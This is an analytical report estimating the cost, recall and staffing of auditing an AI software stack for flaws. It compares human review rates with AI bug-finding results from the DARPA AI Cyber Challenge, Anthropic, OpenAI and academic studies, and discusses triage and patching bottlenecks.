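Reviewers can't read code carefully for eight hours a day. Smart Bear's limit of 60 to 90 minutes applies to one session, and a reviewer could reasonably do three 80-minute sessions a day, or four hours in total, with other work between them. Assuming four hours a day and 220 working days a year gives 880 hours of careful review. Three hours a day would give 660 hours, and five would give 1,100. The rest of the working day goes on building and testing the software, triage, meetings and reports.

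| Kind of review | Lines per hour | Lines per person-year | Basis for the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick security review of small, similar programs | 810 | 710,000 | Measured for one reviewer (Finifter and Wagner) |
| Single careful reading | 200 | 176,000 | Threshold tested by Kemerer and Paulk |
| Adversarial audit with two readings | 50 | 44,000 | Assumed: 100 lines an hour for each reading |
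| Formal proof | – | 435 | Measured for seL4's correctness proof |

For planning, 200 lines an hour is the best-supported rate for a single careful reading. Reviewers may need to go half as fast through dense C code that manages memory or coordinates GPUs, and could read simple Python code at 400 lines an hour. The rate for adversarial review has weaker support. It is close to Lucent's 45 lines per person-hour, but that figure includes meetings and the code author's time. Lucent's reviewers were also looking for ordinary defects.

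### How many auditors are there?

There is no reliable estimate of how many people are qualified to audit this kind of software. Counts of the whole cybersecurity workforce don't help, because most of those people run networks, respond to incidents or manage compliance, and few could review a GPU driver. The 30-developer experiment also suggests that years of experience are a poor predictor of who could.

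The Open Source Technology Improvement Fund arranges professional audits for open-source projects. It has listed 100 projects as completed, under way or planned, at an average cost of about $74,000. One of its projects, the Unbound audit, raised $139,000 for 44 person-days, according to SIDN's *Unbound version 1.9.6 improved following security audit*. At that rate, about $3,160 a day, $74,000 buys 23 days, and all 100 projects would take roughly 2,300 person-days, or between 10 and 11 person-years. This is a rough estimate, because prices vary and some of the money probably covered other costs, but one large AI project could easily need more auditing than that in a single year.

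The same specialists also work on multiple audits. According to X41 D-Sec's reports on BIND 9, Unbound and in-toto, six people filled the ten places on the audit teams, and one of them worked on all three audits. Some repetition is natural because the reports come from a single firm. A state-backed project would have a smaller pool of specialists, since it would probably require security clearance and exclude most foreign nationals.

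A project could test each candidate reviewer on a few thousand lines of C++ or Python with known flaws, and record how long the review takes, how many of the flaws the candidate finds and how many false alarms they raise. The results would give the project its own values for review rate, recall and triage. Comparing the flaws that different candidates missed would also show whether putting them on the same team is likely to help.

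## How fast can AI systems review code, and how much do they find?

Reading all 392 million lines of the broad stack once would cost about $100,000 at the list price of Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic introduced in April 2026. Speed is rarely the limit, because a project can run hundreds of copies of a model at once. A serious search costs more per line than a single reading by the same model, because the system repeatedly rereads and runs suspicious code. The share of flaws found varies widely between tests. In a US government competition, seven systems together found 86 percent of the planted flaws, but in a study of whole repositories, the best of ten models found 21 percent of the known bugs.

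### The steps of an AI code audit

Most AI audits use agents. An agent is a language model that can issue commands, such as opening a file or running a program, and choose its next command based on the result. A program called a harness starts the agents and collects their reports.

In *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026), each audit began with an agent writing a description of the project's purpose, its architecture and the inputs it accepts. A script then listed which functions call which. An agent working on one file could use both to see how the rest of the program depends on it.

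The next step is to choose targets, and *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic does this. The model rates every file from 1 to 5. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and a file that interprets data from the internet might get a 5. Agents then work through the files, starting with the highest-rated. Each agent takes a different file, which makes them less likely to report the same flaw hundreds of times.

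Each agent reads its file and forms a hypothesis about what could go wrong. For example, FFmpeg, a widely used video library, divides each frame into numbered slices. It counts them with a 32-bit number but records them in a table with 16-bit entries, where the value 65,535 means "no slice here". The hypothesis is that in a frame with 65,536 slices, the program would mistake a real slice for an empty space and then write outside its own memory.

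The agent tests the hypothesis by running the code. For FFmpeg, the test is a video file with that many slices. A sanitizer, a tool that stops a program when it misuses memory, shows whether the error happens. If it doesn't, the agent can add logging, revise the hypothesis and try again. The FFmpeg bug had been exploitable since 2010, and years of automated testing and human review had missed it.

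Finally, the harness removes duplicates and weak reports. Grouping crashes by location helps, but it can merge separate flaws. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of a bug-finding competition, describes five flaws planted in one function of the proxy program Shadowsocks. Tools that grouped crashes by function treated them as a single flaw. Anthropic also has a separate agent check whether each report is real and important.

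### Reading every line or searching for flaws

The cost of having an AI system read a program once is proportional to the amount of code. When agents search a program instead, they may never open most of the files but return to one function dozens of times. "Scanned" can describe either process, so it helps to ask which one the AI system did.

An AI system can find bugs without reading the code closely. The security company Trail of Bits asked OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber to look for a dangerous class of bug in zlib, a compression library that people had already reviewed thoroughly. According to the company's *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day*, the model skipped a close reading and built tools for fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. The tools, which would have taken a skilled researcher weeks to build, covered a dozen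 entry points and exposed several flaws.

However, in the tests reported in *Antaeus* (2026), agents that set their own priorities inspected only some of the functions. To cover every file, a project has to assign each one to an agent and keep a record, as Paina and colleagues did. They split 20 repositories into 740 sets of files and gave each set its own session.

Cost and recall are better measures of an AI reviewer than lines per hour, because a project can increase speed by paying for more copies. In the same study, the repositories contained about 1.14 million lines, and each of the 740 sessions had a limit of three hours. One agent doing all the sessions in turn would take at most 2,220 hours, a rate of at least 510 lines an hour. With 740 agents working in parallel, the review would take at most three hours, a rate of at least 380,000 lines an hour.

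### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The best-documented test of AI bug-finding is the AI Cyber Challenge, run by DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. In the final, held in August 2025, seven systems worked for around 143 hours without human help. They searched real C and Java programs, including curl and Wireshark, to which the organisers had added flaws. The systems had 12 hours for each challenge that covered a whole program and six for each that covered a set of recent changes. A system proved it had found a flaw by submitting an input that triggered the flaw.

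The systems found 54 of the inserted flaws. Carney, in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge*, put the total at 70, which gives a detection rate of 77 percent. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) now carries a correction that lowers the total to 63, which raises the rate to 86 percent. In the semifinal a year earlier, the rate was 37 percent.

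DARPA also reports 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. Zhang and colleagues list 25, perhaps because they had longer to examine the results.

The 86 percent counts every flaw that at least one of the seven systems found. The published scores give a rough idea of how each system did alone. A team earned between one and two points per flaw, depending on how quickly it submitted proof, so it found at least half as many flaws as it earned points. The table uses the scores in Carney's slides and assumes that only the inserted flaws earned points.

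| Team | Points for finding flaws | Minimum found | Share of the 63 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 79.71 | 40 | 63% |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 70.37 | 36 | 57% |
| Theori | 58.12 | 30 | 48% |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 54.81 | 28 | 44% |
| Trail of Bits | 52.49 | 27 | 43% |
| Shellphish | 47.94 | 24 | 38% |
| Lacrosse | 1.68 | 1 | 2% |

The true numbers are probably somewhat higher. Most teams submitted most of their work in the first quarter of each challenge, and a flaw proved at the end of that quarter earned 1.75 points. If Team Atlanta averaged 1.75 points per flaw, it found about 46 flaws, or 73 percent.

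Breakdowns also lowered some teams' scores a lot. The systems from Trail of Bits and Theori stopped working partway through the final, and Lacrosse's crashed after producing more than 1,200 proofs of the same flaw. A low score may therefore reflect a system's reliability more than its ability to find bugs.

Language models account for only part of the result. Zhang and colleagues tested an ordinary fuzzer, with no language model, on the 63 flaws, and it found 34. The seven systems found 22 that the fuzzer missed. Fifteen of those were in challenges that covered recent changes, which gave the systems a rough location to search.

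An auditor of an AI stack would face harder conditions. The organisers supplied small test programs that led to the flaws, but an auditor of a GPU library might have to write those programs first. Most of the flaws also caused a visible failure such as a crash, whereas a fault that slightly changes a sum during training wouldn't crash anything.

### What the competition cost per line

The seven teams spent $359,000, of which $82,000 was for language models and the rest for cloud computers. DARPA says they analysed 54 million lines of code. Their total spending comes to $0.0066 per line, but this figure is easy to misuse.

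DARPA's figure of 54 million lines almost certainly counts the same projects several times. Zhang and colleagues give the size of each project and the number of scored challenges based on it. By their figures, the 48 scored challenges total about 43 million lines, of which 34 million are Wireshark, counted seven times. Counting each project once leaves 9.6 million. Five unscored challenges and a different way of counting lines may account for the other 11 million in DARPA's figure.

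The $359,000 also paid for seven systems to search the same code. Team Atlanta spent $103,300 on its own.

| | Spending | Per line, using DARPA's 54 million | Per line, using 9.6 million distinct lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven teams | $359,000 | $0.0066 | $0.037 |
| Team Atlanta | $103,300 | $0.0019 | $0.011 |

Even the figures in the last column may be too low for a full search. In 32 of the 48 scored challenges, the systems only had to look for flaws in a set of changes. The other 16 covered whole programs, with about 8.4 million lines of code in total, more than half of them in Wireshark.

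### What newer models have found in real software

AI systems have improved a lot since that final. Carlini and colleagues ran several Anthropic models once on each of about 7,000 entry points in open-source projects. Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, caused 250 to 275 crashes of the two mildest kinds they recorded. Mythos Preview caused 595 such crashes, and in ten other cases it took complete control of the program.

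They also give the cost of two longer searches. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost about $10,000. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. The most serious was a 27-year-old bug that let an attacker crash a machine over the network. The run that found that bug cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed, so the figure to use for planning is the cost of the whole search.

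Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company then used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects and found 23,019 possible vulnerabilities. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 that the model had rated high or critical and confirmed that 90.6 percent were real. The report doesn't give the number of lines scanned, the number of tokens used or the cost. If the agents followed the file ranking that Carlini and colleagues describe, they may have skipped many low-ranked files.

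The same report says Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview. That was over ten times as many as Mozilla had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6.

OpenAI used GPT-5.5-Cyber on the Linux kernel. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), the model "identified security-relevant components across more than 30 million lines of code" and flagged hundreds of possible problems. It then produced 24 working attacks that give an ordinary user more control of the machine, and eight that leak information about the kernel's memory. Thirty million lines is close to the size of the whole kernel, but OpenAI's wording suggests the model picked out parts to examine rather than reading every line closely. OpenAI published no token count or cost.

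OpenAI's models also found a 23-year-old flaw in OpenBSD that lets a local user take over the machine. Carlini and colleagues considered a remote crash their worst finding in OpenBSD, so their thousand runs may well have missed the local takeover flaw. All these figures come from companies reporting on their own products, and they are better evidence of what the models can find than of what they miss.

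Tenable's *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview* describes the cost of using the model to an outside customer. Tenable, a security company, had 11 experts test the model for a month, and they used more than 40 billion tokens. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word, and AI companies charge by the token. One analyst used more than 10 billion tokens, which cost $41,700. Tenable estimates that continuous use at that level would cost nearly $500,000 a year per analyst.

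### The cost of reading every line once

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* page lists Mythos Preview at $25 per million input tokens (the text the model reads) and $125 per million output tokens (the text it writes). The table assumes 10 tokens per line of code. The true figure depends on the programming language and the model, and a project's team can measure it on a sample of their own code.

| Code | Lines | Input tokens | Input cost |
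|---|---|---|---|
| Lean stack | 8.2 million | 82 million | $2,050 |
| Linux kernel | 32.45 million | 325 million | $8,100 |
| Broad stack | 392 million | 3.92 billion | $98,000 |

The model also has to write down what it finds. If it writes one token for every ten it reads, the broad stack adds 392 million output tokens, which cost $49,000 and bring the total to $147,000. A single reading is still small compared with a real search. Tenable's one analyst used more than twice as many tokens in a month as reading the broad stack once would take.

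An audit with the same model would cost more than having it read the code once. To judge a function, an agent usually needs to see the code that calls it, so it reads many lines more than once. It also has to test suspected flaws, and each test adds commands, error messages and logs to the text it processes.

Long sessions multiply the tokens further because a model normally processes the whole conversation again at each step. If an agent takes 50 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens, the conversation ends up 100,000 tokens long, but the model has processed 2.55 million tokens in total (2,000 at the first step, 4,000 at the second and so on). Providers usually charge much less when the model rereads text it has just processed, which probably explains why Tenable's analyst paid about $4 per million tokens when the list price for input is $25. A first reading of new code wouldn't get much of this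 discount.

Using a cheaper model can save more than all of this adds to the cost. At Mythos Preview's list price, one reading costs $0.25 per 1,000 lines in input alone. Paina and colleagues ran all 740 of their sessions with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for $73, or about $0.06 per 1,000 lines. So $98,000 is a lower bound for an audit with Mythos Preview at list price, but an audit with a cheaper model could cost less.

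### Why a high true-positive rate says nothing about recall

Suppose a program has 100 flaws and a reviewer reports only one of them. The share of reports that are correct is 100 percent, but recall, the share of flaws found, is 1 percent. Checking that report can't reveal the other 99 flaws.

Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to look for bugs in Firefox and sent Mozilla 112 reports, all of which proved to be real. Mozilla later fixed another 271 vulnerabilities while testing a newer model, Mythos Preview. If those were all in the code Opus 4.6 examined, it found at most 29 percent of the vulnerabilities there (112 of 383). This limit is rough because some of the 271 may have been in new code or in parts of the browser that Opus 4.6 wasn't asked to examine.

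The true-positive rate also depends on which kinds of bugs a system looks for. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors, partly because a sanitizer can confirm them automatically. A system that reports only bugs confirmed this way will have very few false alarms, but it will leave out flaws that no tool can confirm, such as a faulty permission check that lets the wrong user read a file.

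### Studies that measure recall

Paina and colleagues measured recall in real code. They took copies of 20 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript repositories as they stood on 1 January 2025, then searched the next 18 months of changes for fixes to bugs that were already in those copies. They found 2,457 such bugs, ran ten models on the old copies, and counted how many of the bugs each model reported.

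| Model and setting | Recall | Findings | Cost | Cost per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high effort | 20.8% | 8,285 | $1,185 | $1.04 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, extra-high effort | 17.3% | 6,636 | $131 | $0.11 |
| Muse Spark 1.3, high effort | 15.9% | 8,372 | $164 | $0.14 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, high effort | 15.2% | 5,019 | $73 | $0.06 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, medium effort | 7.9% | 3,472 | $421 | $0.37 |
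| GPT-5.6 Luna, one session per repository | 0.9% | 65 | $1 | under $0.01 |

The last row shows how poorly a simple instruction can work. An agent asked to audit a whole repository in one session reported a handful of bugs and stopped. Splitting the files among many sessions raised recall roughly tenfold. Higher effort settings also helped. GPT-5.6 Luna's recall rose from 5.3 percent at the lowest setting to 17.3 percent at the highest, while the cost rose from $8 to $131.

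Most of the findings were real, even though few matched the list. A panel of AI judges accepted about 85 percent of a sample as valid, and its verdicts agreed with a human grader's 93 percent of the time. Recall in this study was 21 percent or less.

The agents tended to find different bugs from the ones developers fixed. Wrong arithmetic or comparisons made up 18.5 percent of the agents' findings, compared with 9.9 percent of the developers' fixes. The agents found relatively few cases where a program failed to handle an input it was supposed to support. This bias might suit an auditor looking for sabotage of a training run, where an arithmetic error could do a lot of damage. However, nobody had tried to hide the errors in this comparison, as a saboteur might.

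True recall could be slightly higher than 21 percent, because the researchers' own checks suggest that between 8.5 and 12 percent of the bugs on the list may be wrongly included. Most of the bugs are not security flaws, and none involve memory errors, which the three languages largely prevent. The study didn't test Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5-Cyber. Developers discovered these bugs through 18 months of work and user complaints, and nobody has measured how many a human auditor would have found by reading the same code.

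Recall was higher in a test on security flaws at Airbnb. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, collected vulnerabilities that outside researchers, hired testers and the company's own engineers had already found. They kept only flaws that were in the code just before the fix and gone just after, which gave them a reliable answer key. They showed three models either the pull request that introduced the flaw or the repository before the fix.

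GPT-5.5 did best on the 40 pull requests, finding 57 percent of the flaws after the researchers had improved its instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best on the 49 repository cases, finding 69 percent. Because there were so few cases, the true figures could plausibly be anywhere from 42 to 72 percent for the pull requests and from 56 to 81 percent for the repositories. The test included only flaws that people had already found.

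| Test | What the systems had to find | Best result from one system | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Cyber Challenge | 63 planted flaws | At least 63% | Supplied test programs led to the flaws |
| Airbnb, repositories | 49 known vulnerabilities | 69% | People had already found every flaw |
| Airbnb, pull requests | 40 known vulnerabilities | 57% | Same, and only a small change to review |
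| PROBE | 2,457 ordinary bugs | 20.8% | Few security flaws and no memory errors |

Auditors of an AI stack could reasonably assume that one careful AI review finds between a fifth and two thirds of the accidental flaws. The lower end seems safer for large code bases without good tests. Auditors could narrow the range by repeating Airbnb's method on old versions of the stack's dependencies, such as PyTorch or vLLM, with flaws that developers have since fixed. Those flaws should have become public after the model's training ended, because earlier ones may be in its training data.

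### What repeated runs add

A language model can give different answers to the same request, so a second run often finds something new. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes a scanner that looks for patterns from past security fixes and has a model check each match. Ten identical scans of Pillow, a Python library for images, each produced between 125 and 147 findings. Together they produced 243 different findings, of which only 56 appeared in all ten scans. On average, three scans found 76 percent of the 243, and five found 86 percent.

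The combined total includes only what the scanner reported, so those percentages don't measure recall, the share of all flaws that were found. More runs can catch a flaw that the model misclassified the first time, but not one that matches none of the scanner's patterns.

Repeated AI scans may report real flaws more consistently than false alarms. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), from a company that sells a code scanner, repeated each AI scan five times. Of the AI reports that matched findings from Snyk's own scanner, 85 percent appeared in all five runs, compared with 14 percent of the other reports. Some of those others could still be real flaws that Snyk's scanner missed, so a project shouldn't discard a report just because it appeared only once.

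Repeated runs of a model find far fewer bugs than the recall formula for several independent reviewers predicts. In Paina and colleagues' study, one run of Muse Spark 1.3 found 15.9 percent of the bugs on average. Five independent reviewers with that recall would together find 58 percent, but five runs of the model found only 26.7 percent because they kept finding the same bugs. The five runs still found more bugs than one run of GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort, and cost $820 instead of $1,185, although a larger share of Muse Spark's findings were false alarms.

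Switching to another company's model doesn't solve this problem, because that model tends to miss the same bugs. Another model had an 87 percent chance of finding a bug that GPT-5.6 Luna found in all nine of its runs, but only a 5 percent chance of finding one that Luna never found. Adding a second model is therefore a weaker check than using a different method.

The bugs that developers fixed were more likely to require a particular environment, precise timing or a person looking at the output, while the agents mainly inspected code. For an AI stack, an auditor could extend the comparison tests suggested for cuBLAS to jobs that run on many GPUs, since some faults in how GPUs combine their results appear only on a real cluster.

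## Who checks and fixes what AI review finds?

AI systems now find flaws faster than people can check and fix them. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had sent 5,087 reports of possible vulnerabilities to the maintainers of open-source projects and knew of patches for 629. A state project could avoid much of the wait for maintainers by patching its own copies of the software. But it would have to reapply those patches to every new version, and it couldn't repair closed-source code such as NVIDIA's GPU libraries.

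### One flaw, from report to fix

Trail of Bits keeps a public list of the flaws it has reported under Patch the Planet, the open-source security project it runs with OpenAI. One entry concerns vLLM, the serving engine in the lean stack. Models in the InternVL family cut each image into crops before reading it. A user's request could set the maximum number of crops, and vLLM made them all before checking whether the prompt was too long, so a small image could use up a lot of memory.

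To reproduce a flaw like this, an engineer sends such a request to a test server and watches its memory use. She then judges how serious the flaw is, which depends on who can send requests. On a public service, a stranger might slow the server down for everyone, but a training cluster that never runs vLLM is unaffected. Trail of Bits rated the flaw medium severity.

She also looks for duplicates. The list has similar entries for Gemma 3, MiniCPM, DeepSeek-OCR and several other models, and one for image settings in general. If one missing check causes several of these, a single patch could fix them all, and the number of reports would overstate the number of flaws.

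Her report gives the version, the request that triggers the flaw and its effect. It normally goes privately to the maintainers, who often have 90 days to release a fix before the details become public. The patch might cap the number of crops or check the prompt's length earlier. Testing has to show that the attack now fails and that ordinary large images still work. The maintainers then accept the patch and release a new version, which protects only the servers that install it. In companies, a patch for client software can take more than six months to reach 90 percent of machines, according to research cited in *SoK: Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026).

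### Which steps still need people

AI agents have done most of the technical steps on their own. Lbath and colleagues reviewed the evidence published up to early November 2026 and found that agents had discovered, reproduced and patched flaws in real software without human help, and had checked their own patches. The evidence that agents can check their own patches is the weakest, because it comes mostly from the agents' developers.

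| Step | What AI systems can do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce | Prove flaws that cause a crash or allow a working attack | Examine flaws that cause no visible failure |
| Judge severity | Suggest a rating | Decide what matters for this project |
| Find duplicates | Compare a report with those already open | Settle doubtful cases |
| Write the report | Draft it | Check it before sending |
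| Patch | Write a fix | Choose a fix that suits the program's design |
| Test | Write and run tests | Decide whether the tests cover enough |
| Release | Prepare the new version | Accept or reject the change |
| Install | Roll it out | Decide when to interrupt a service or training run |

Removing duplicates is the easiest sorting task to automate, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet*. This task matters because people using the same tools find the same bugs. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026) reports that Linus Torvalds called the Linux kernel's security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" because of such duplicates.

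Judging severity is harder to automate. Trail of Bits found that models rate everything as critical unless someone gives them criteria. Good security documentation for pyca/cryptography, a Python encryption library, sharply reduced false alarms. A state project should therefore write down who might attack each system, and how, before it starts a large scan.

Patches also need checking. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* describes a test on the 63 flaws from the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge. The best agents of early 2026 correctly patched about 45 of them, while an agent from 2025 patched 33. Even patches that people have reviewed can introduce new faults. Trail of Bits found 21 such regressions in a little over 130 changes that maintainers had already merged, according to Exame's *OpenAI acelera busca por falhas, mas correções viram gargalo da defesa*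 (2026). Sixteen affected how the software worked, and none weakened a security protection.

Lbath and colleagues cite a much lower failure rate for OpenAI's Defense Factory, a patching service for selected partners, where users rolled back 0.53 percent of fixes. But people roll back a fix only when they notice it causing problems, so a patch that only partly fixes a flaw would probably stay in place.

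### What happened to Anthropic's findings

Anthropic's scan of open-source software provides the best public record of how many findings get through each stage. Coopersmith (2026) copied the May totals for reports and patches into a mailing-list post, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The November figures come from the dashboard itself, which Anthropic (2026) updates every few weeks.

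| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates the models found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Candidates that reviewers assessed | 1,752 (rated high or critical) | 6,376 (all severities) |
| Findings they confirmed as real | 1,587 (90.6%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reports sent after this triage | 467 | 1,862 |
| Reports sent without it | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| All reports sent | 1,596 | 5,087 |
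| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patches Anthropic knew of | 97 | 629 |

The model rated 6,202 of the May candidates high or critical. Reviewers assessed 1,752 of these and agreed with the rating for 1,094, or 62.4 percent. Almost a third of the flaws they confirmed as real were less serious than the model had rated them.

The percentages in the table have different denominators. The 90.6 percent covers only findings that the model rated serious, while the 94.2 percent covers findings of every severity. The November figure also counts a finding as real if someone had already reported it or the maintainers are unlikely to fix it.

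Anthropic calls a vulnerability "disclosed" once it has told the maintainers, even if the public doesn't know about it. It sent most of the 5,087 disclosed findings without an outside check, sometimes because maintainers had asked for them that way, so some may be false alarms. Known patches cover 12 percent of the disclosed findings. That figure doesn't measure the share of real flaws that maintainers have fixed, because the disclosed findings may include false alarms and don't include every confirmed flaw. Reviewers had confirmed about 4,100 more findings than Anthropic had reported after triage. Some of these duplicate known bugs, and Anthropic says it lacks the capacity to report many of the others.

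The patch count is probably too low, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and Anthropic then has to find the patch by scanning the code with Claude. Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* found patches that predated Anthropic's report. Under Anthropic's glossary, only patches that land after the report count, so fixes like these should now be left out.

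In May, many reports were also too recent to have been patched, but that explains less of the gap in November. Even if all 629 patches were for the 1,596 reports sent by May, about three fifths of those reports would still have no known patch more than five months later. A few of the 1,596 were probably duplicates, which Anthropic has since removed from its totals.

Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of the November reports, or 71 percent, so most of the delay comes after they know about the problem. *Copilot or Culprit?* (2026) offers some evidence on why. It compares bug reports in open-source projects and finds that, after adjusting for project and time, maintainers did less to validate and resolve AI-discovered bugs than other bugs.

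In May, Anthropic reported that high or critical flaws took two weeks to patch on average. But that average covers only finished patches, so it leaves out the slow ones, and maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 such flaws Anthropic had reported. Lbath and colleagues give a better figure for planning, finding that vendors took a median of 96 to 119 days, depending on the year, to fix flaws reported since 2016 through the Zero Day Initiative, a long-running disclosure programme.

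The backlog of candidates that Anthropic hadn't sent to any maintainer also grew, from about 21,400 in May to 32,900 in November. Garrity estimated in June that reporting all the candidates would take about 2.4 years at the pace up to then. At the average pace between May and November, reporting the remaining ones would take about four years, though many wouldn't deserve a report.

### Staffing Patch the Planet

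Patch the Planet puts security engineers between the AI system and the maintainers. Trail of Bits assigned 25 engineers, about a fifth of its staff, to the project's opening sprint for five days, according to WIRED's *OpenAI Launches Full-Scale Effort to Patch Open-Source Bugs*. That is 125 engineer-days for 19 projects, or about 6.6 engineer-days each. Dan Guido, the chief executive of Trail of Bits, told WIRED that the engineers spent only about half the time finding bugs. They spent the rest setting up AI agents that the maintainers could keep using.

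OpenAI says the engineers reviewed every security finding by hand before it reached a maintainer. In the first week they found hundreds of bugs, filed 51 public issues and proposed 64 changes. Maintainers had merged 37 of those changes, though some added tests or features rather than security fixes. The public figures don't include reports that the engineers sent privately.

The Trail of Bits dashboard later showed 2,036 reports in 70 codebases. Maintainers had merged fixes for 466, and another 213 fixes were awaiting their decision. The remaining 1,357 reports still had no patch. The dashboard labelled them "reported + confirmed", which could be misread as the total number of confirmed flaws, but a later version labelled the same group "Awaiting patch". The 2,036 include reports that reviewers closed during triage, so the dashboard doesn't give a true-positive rate.

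About 23 percent of the Patch the Planet reports had led to merged fixes, compared with known patches for 12 percent of Anthropic's. Sending engineers with ready-made patches probably helps, but the maintainers had also volunteered to take part, so the comparison isn't a fair test. Even with this help, patching fell behind: between 25 October and the later version of the dashboard, reports rose from 1,995 to 2,055 while written patches stayed at 679, although the dashboard may record patches late.

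Maintainers can fix flaws quickly when they have the time. The developers of aiohttp, a Python library for web requests, wrote and merged fixes for all eight flaws in one private report within hours.

### How many hours does triage take?

Companies rarely publish the hours they spend on triage. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) recommends that reports on AI bug-finding include validation time, maintainers' review time and the number of accepted fixes per maintainer-hour. Neither Anthropic's nor Trail of Bits' dashboard includes any of these.

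The one direct measurement covers only the quickest part of the job, which is deciding whether a code scanner's warning points to a real flaw. Participants in *Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings* (2026) took a median of 3.5 minutes per warning. The first warning in each block took 5.1 minutes and the fourth took 1.2, so participants spent much of their time getting to know the code. They were right only about half the time, and they didn't have to build a working attack.

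At the other extreme, the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which hosts projects such as Kubernetes, estimates that a report can take hours or days to evaluate (*The AI-driven shift in vulnerability discovery*, 2026). But William Woodruff, a maintainer quoted on Valsorda's blog, says he triages well over a dozen reports a week. Even if he did nothing else in a 40-hour week, he would have less than three and a half hours for each.

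Patch the Planet's sprint gives another rough check. At eight hours a day, 125 engineer-days is 1,000 hours. If "hundreds" of bugs means between 200 and 500, each took two to five hours on average, including the search, the work on agents and any patches. Triage alone would take less time per bug, unless many of the bugs had not yet been triaged.

The assumption of three hours per finding in the worked example at the start is therefore plausible for someone who reproduces the flaw and judges its severity. A project could replace that assumption with a measurement by timing the triage of its first 50 findings, including false alarms. At Elastic, a software company that receives 600 to 850 outside reports a year, analysts spend most of their time on reports that they close as informative or not applicable.

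Automation should bring the hours down. Google estimates that automated triage saves its Chrome team hundreds of developer-hours a month, according to AppSec Santa (2026). Automation will save less time on flaws that no tool can confirm, such as a slightly wrong sum in a GPU library, because a person has to work out the correct answer.

### Would the bottleneck hold up a state project?

Much of the delay in open source comes from waiting for volunteers, and an organisation that controls its own code doesn't have to wait for them. Companies used Anthropic's Claude Security tool to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks. Anthropic says this was faster than its open-source work largely because the companies were fixing their own code. Google fixed 1,072 security bugs in two Chrome releases, more than in the previous 23 combined. AI drafted fixes for most of them, and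 developers reviewed the drafts.

A state project could work the same way on its own copy of vLLM or the Linux kernel. It wouldn't need to persuade a maintainer that a flaw matters, and it could install a patch before telling anyone outside the project. Sometimes it wouldn't need a patch. If it served only its own model, it could delete vLLM's support for InternVL or have the gateway reject requests that set the number of crops.

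The project would still have to reproduce each bug, patch it and test the fix, and it would lose the maintainers' knowledge of the code. An engineer who has just learned how NCCL combines results across GPUs is more likely to break it than someone who has worked on it for years. Such a mistake might not cause a crash, so the project should do the same short training run before and after each batch of patches and compare the results. It could also hire some of the maintainers.

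Installing the fixes also takes planning. Microsoft released nearly 1,000 fixes in a single monthly update in 2026, according to The Stack's *The smallest Patch Tuesday of the rest of your life*. A training cluster that updates only between runs would have to install fixes in large batches.

The project still depends on vendors to fix closed software, because only they can change the source. If it finds a flaw in cuBLAS, it can report the flaw to NVIDIA and avoid the affected operation or switch to open code while it waits for a fix. It can't replace GPU firmware, because NVIDIA's signature check blocks replacements.

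### Keeping private patches working

A private patch changes one version of a program, so the project's engineers have to reapply it when they move to the next version. If the program's developers have rewritten the same lines, someone has to adapt the patch. The patch can also apply without errors but no longer fix the flaw, because the developers have moved the faulty code to another file. Each patch therefore needs a test that repeats the original attack, and the project runs that test after every update.

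Suppose a project keeps 300 private patches and updates its software six times a year, and one patch in ten needs adapting each time. That means 180 adaptations a year. At four hours each, they take 720 of the 880 hours of careful work that one reviewer can do in a year. At two working days each, they take 2,880 hours, which is more than three reviewers can do. All of these inputs are assumptions.

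Staying on an old version instead requires engineers to backport public fixes, which means adapting them to the older code. Trail of Bits says OpenAI's coding agent Codex has cut this from days to hours per fix, with people still reviewing the patches. Linux maintainers have also merged kernel fixes from PortGPT, an open-source agent built for backporting. If the same tools work for private patches, the lower estimate is more realistic. However, Trail of Bits works with OpenAI and hasn't shown that its time savings carry over to other teams.

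The surest way to reduce upkeep is to give the patch to the public project after installing it privately. Once the maintainers accept it, the state no longer has to reapply it to each new version. A state might prefer secrecy, since a public patch shows rivals what it has found and may reveal what software it runs. It could at least hide what software it runs by having a security firm submit the patch under the firm's own name.

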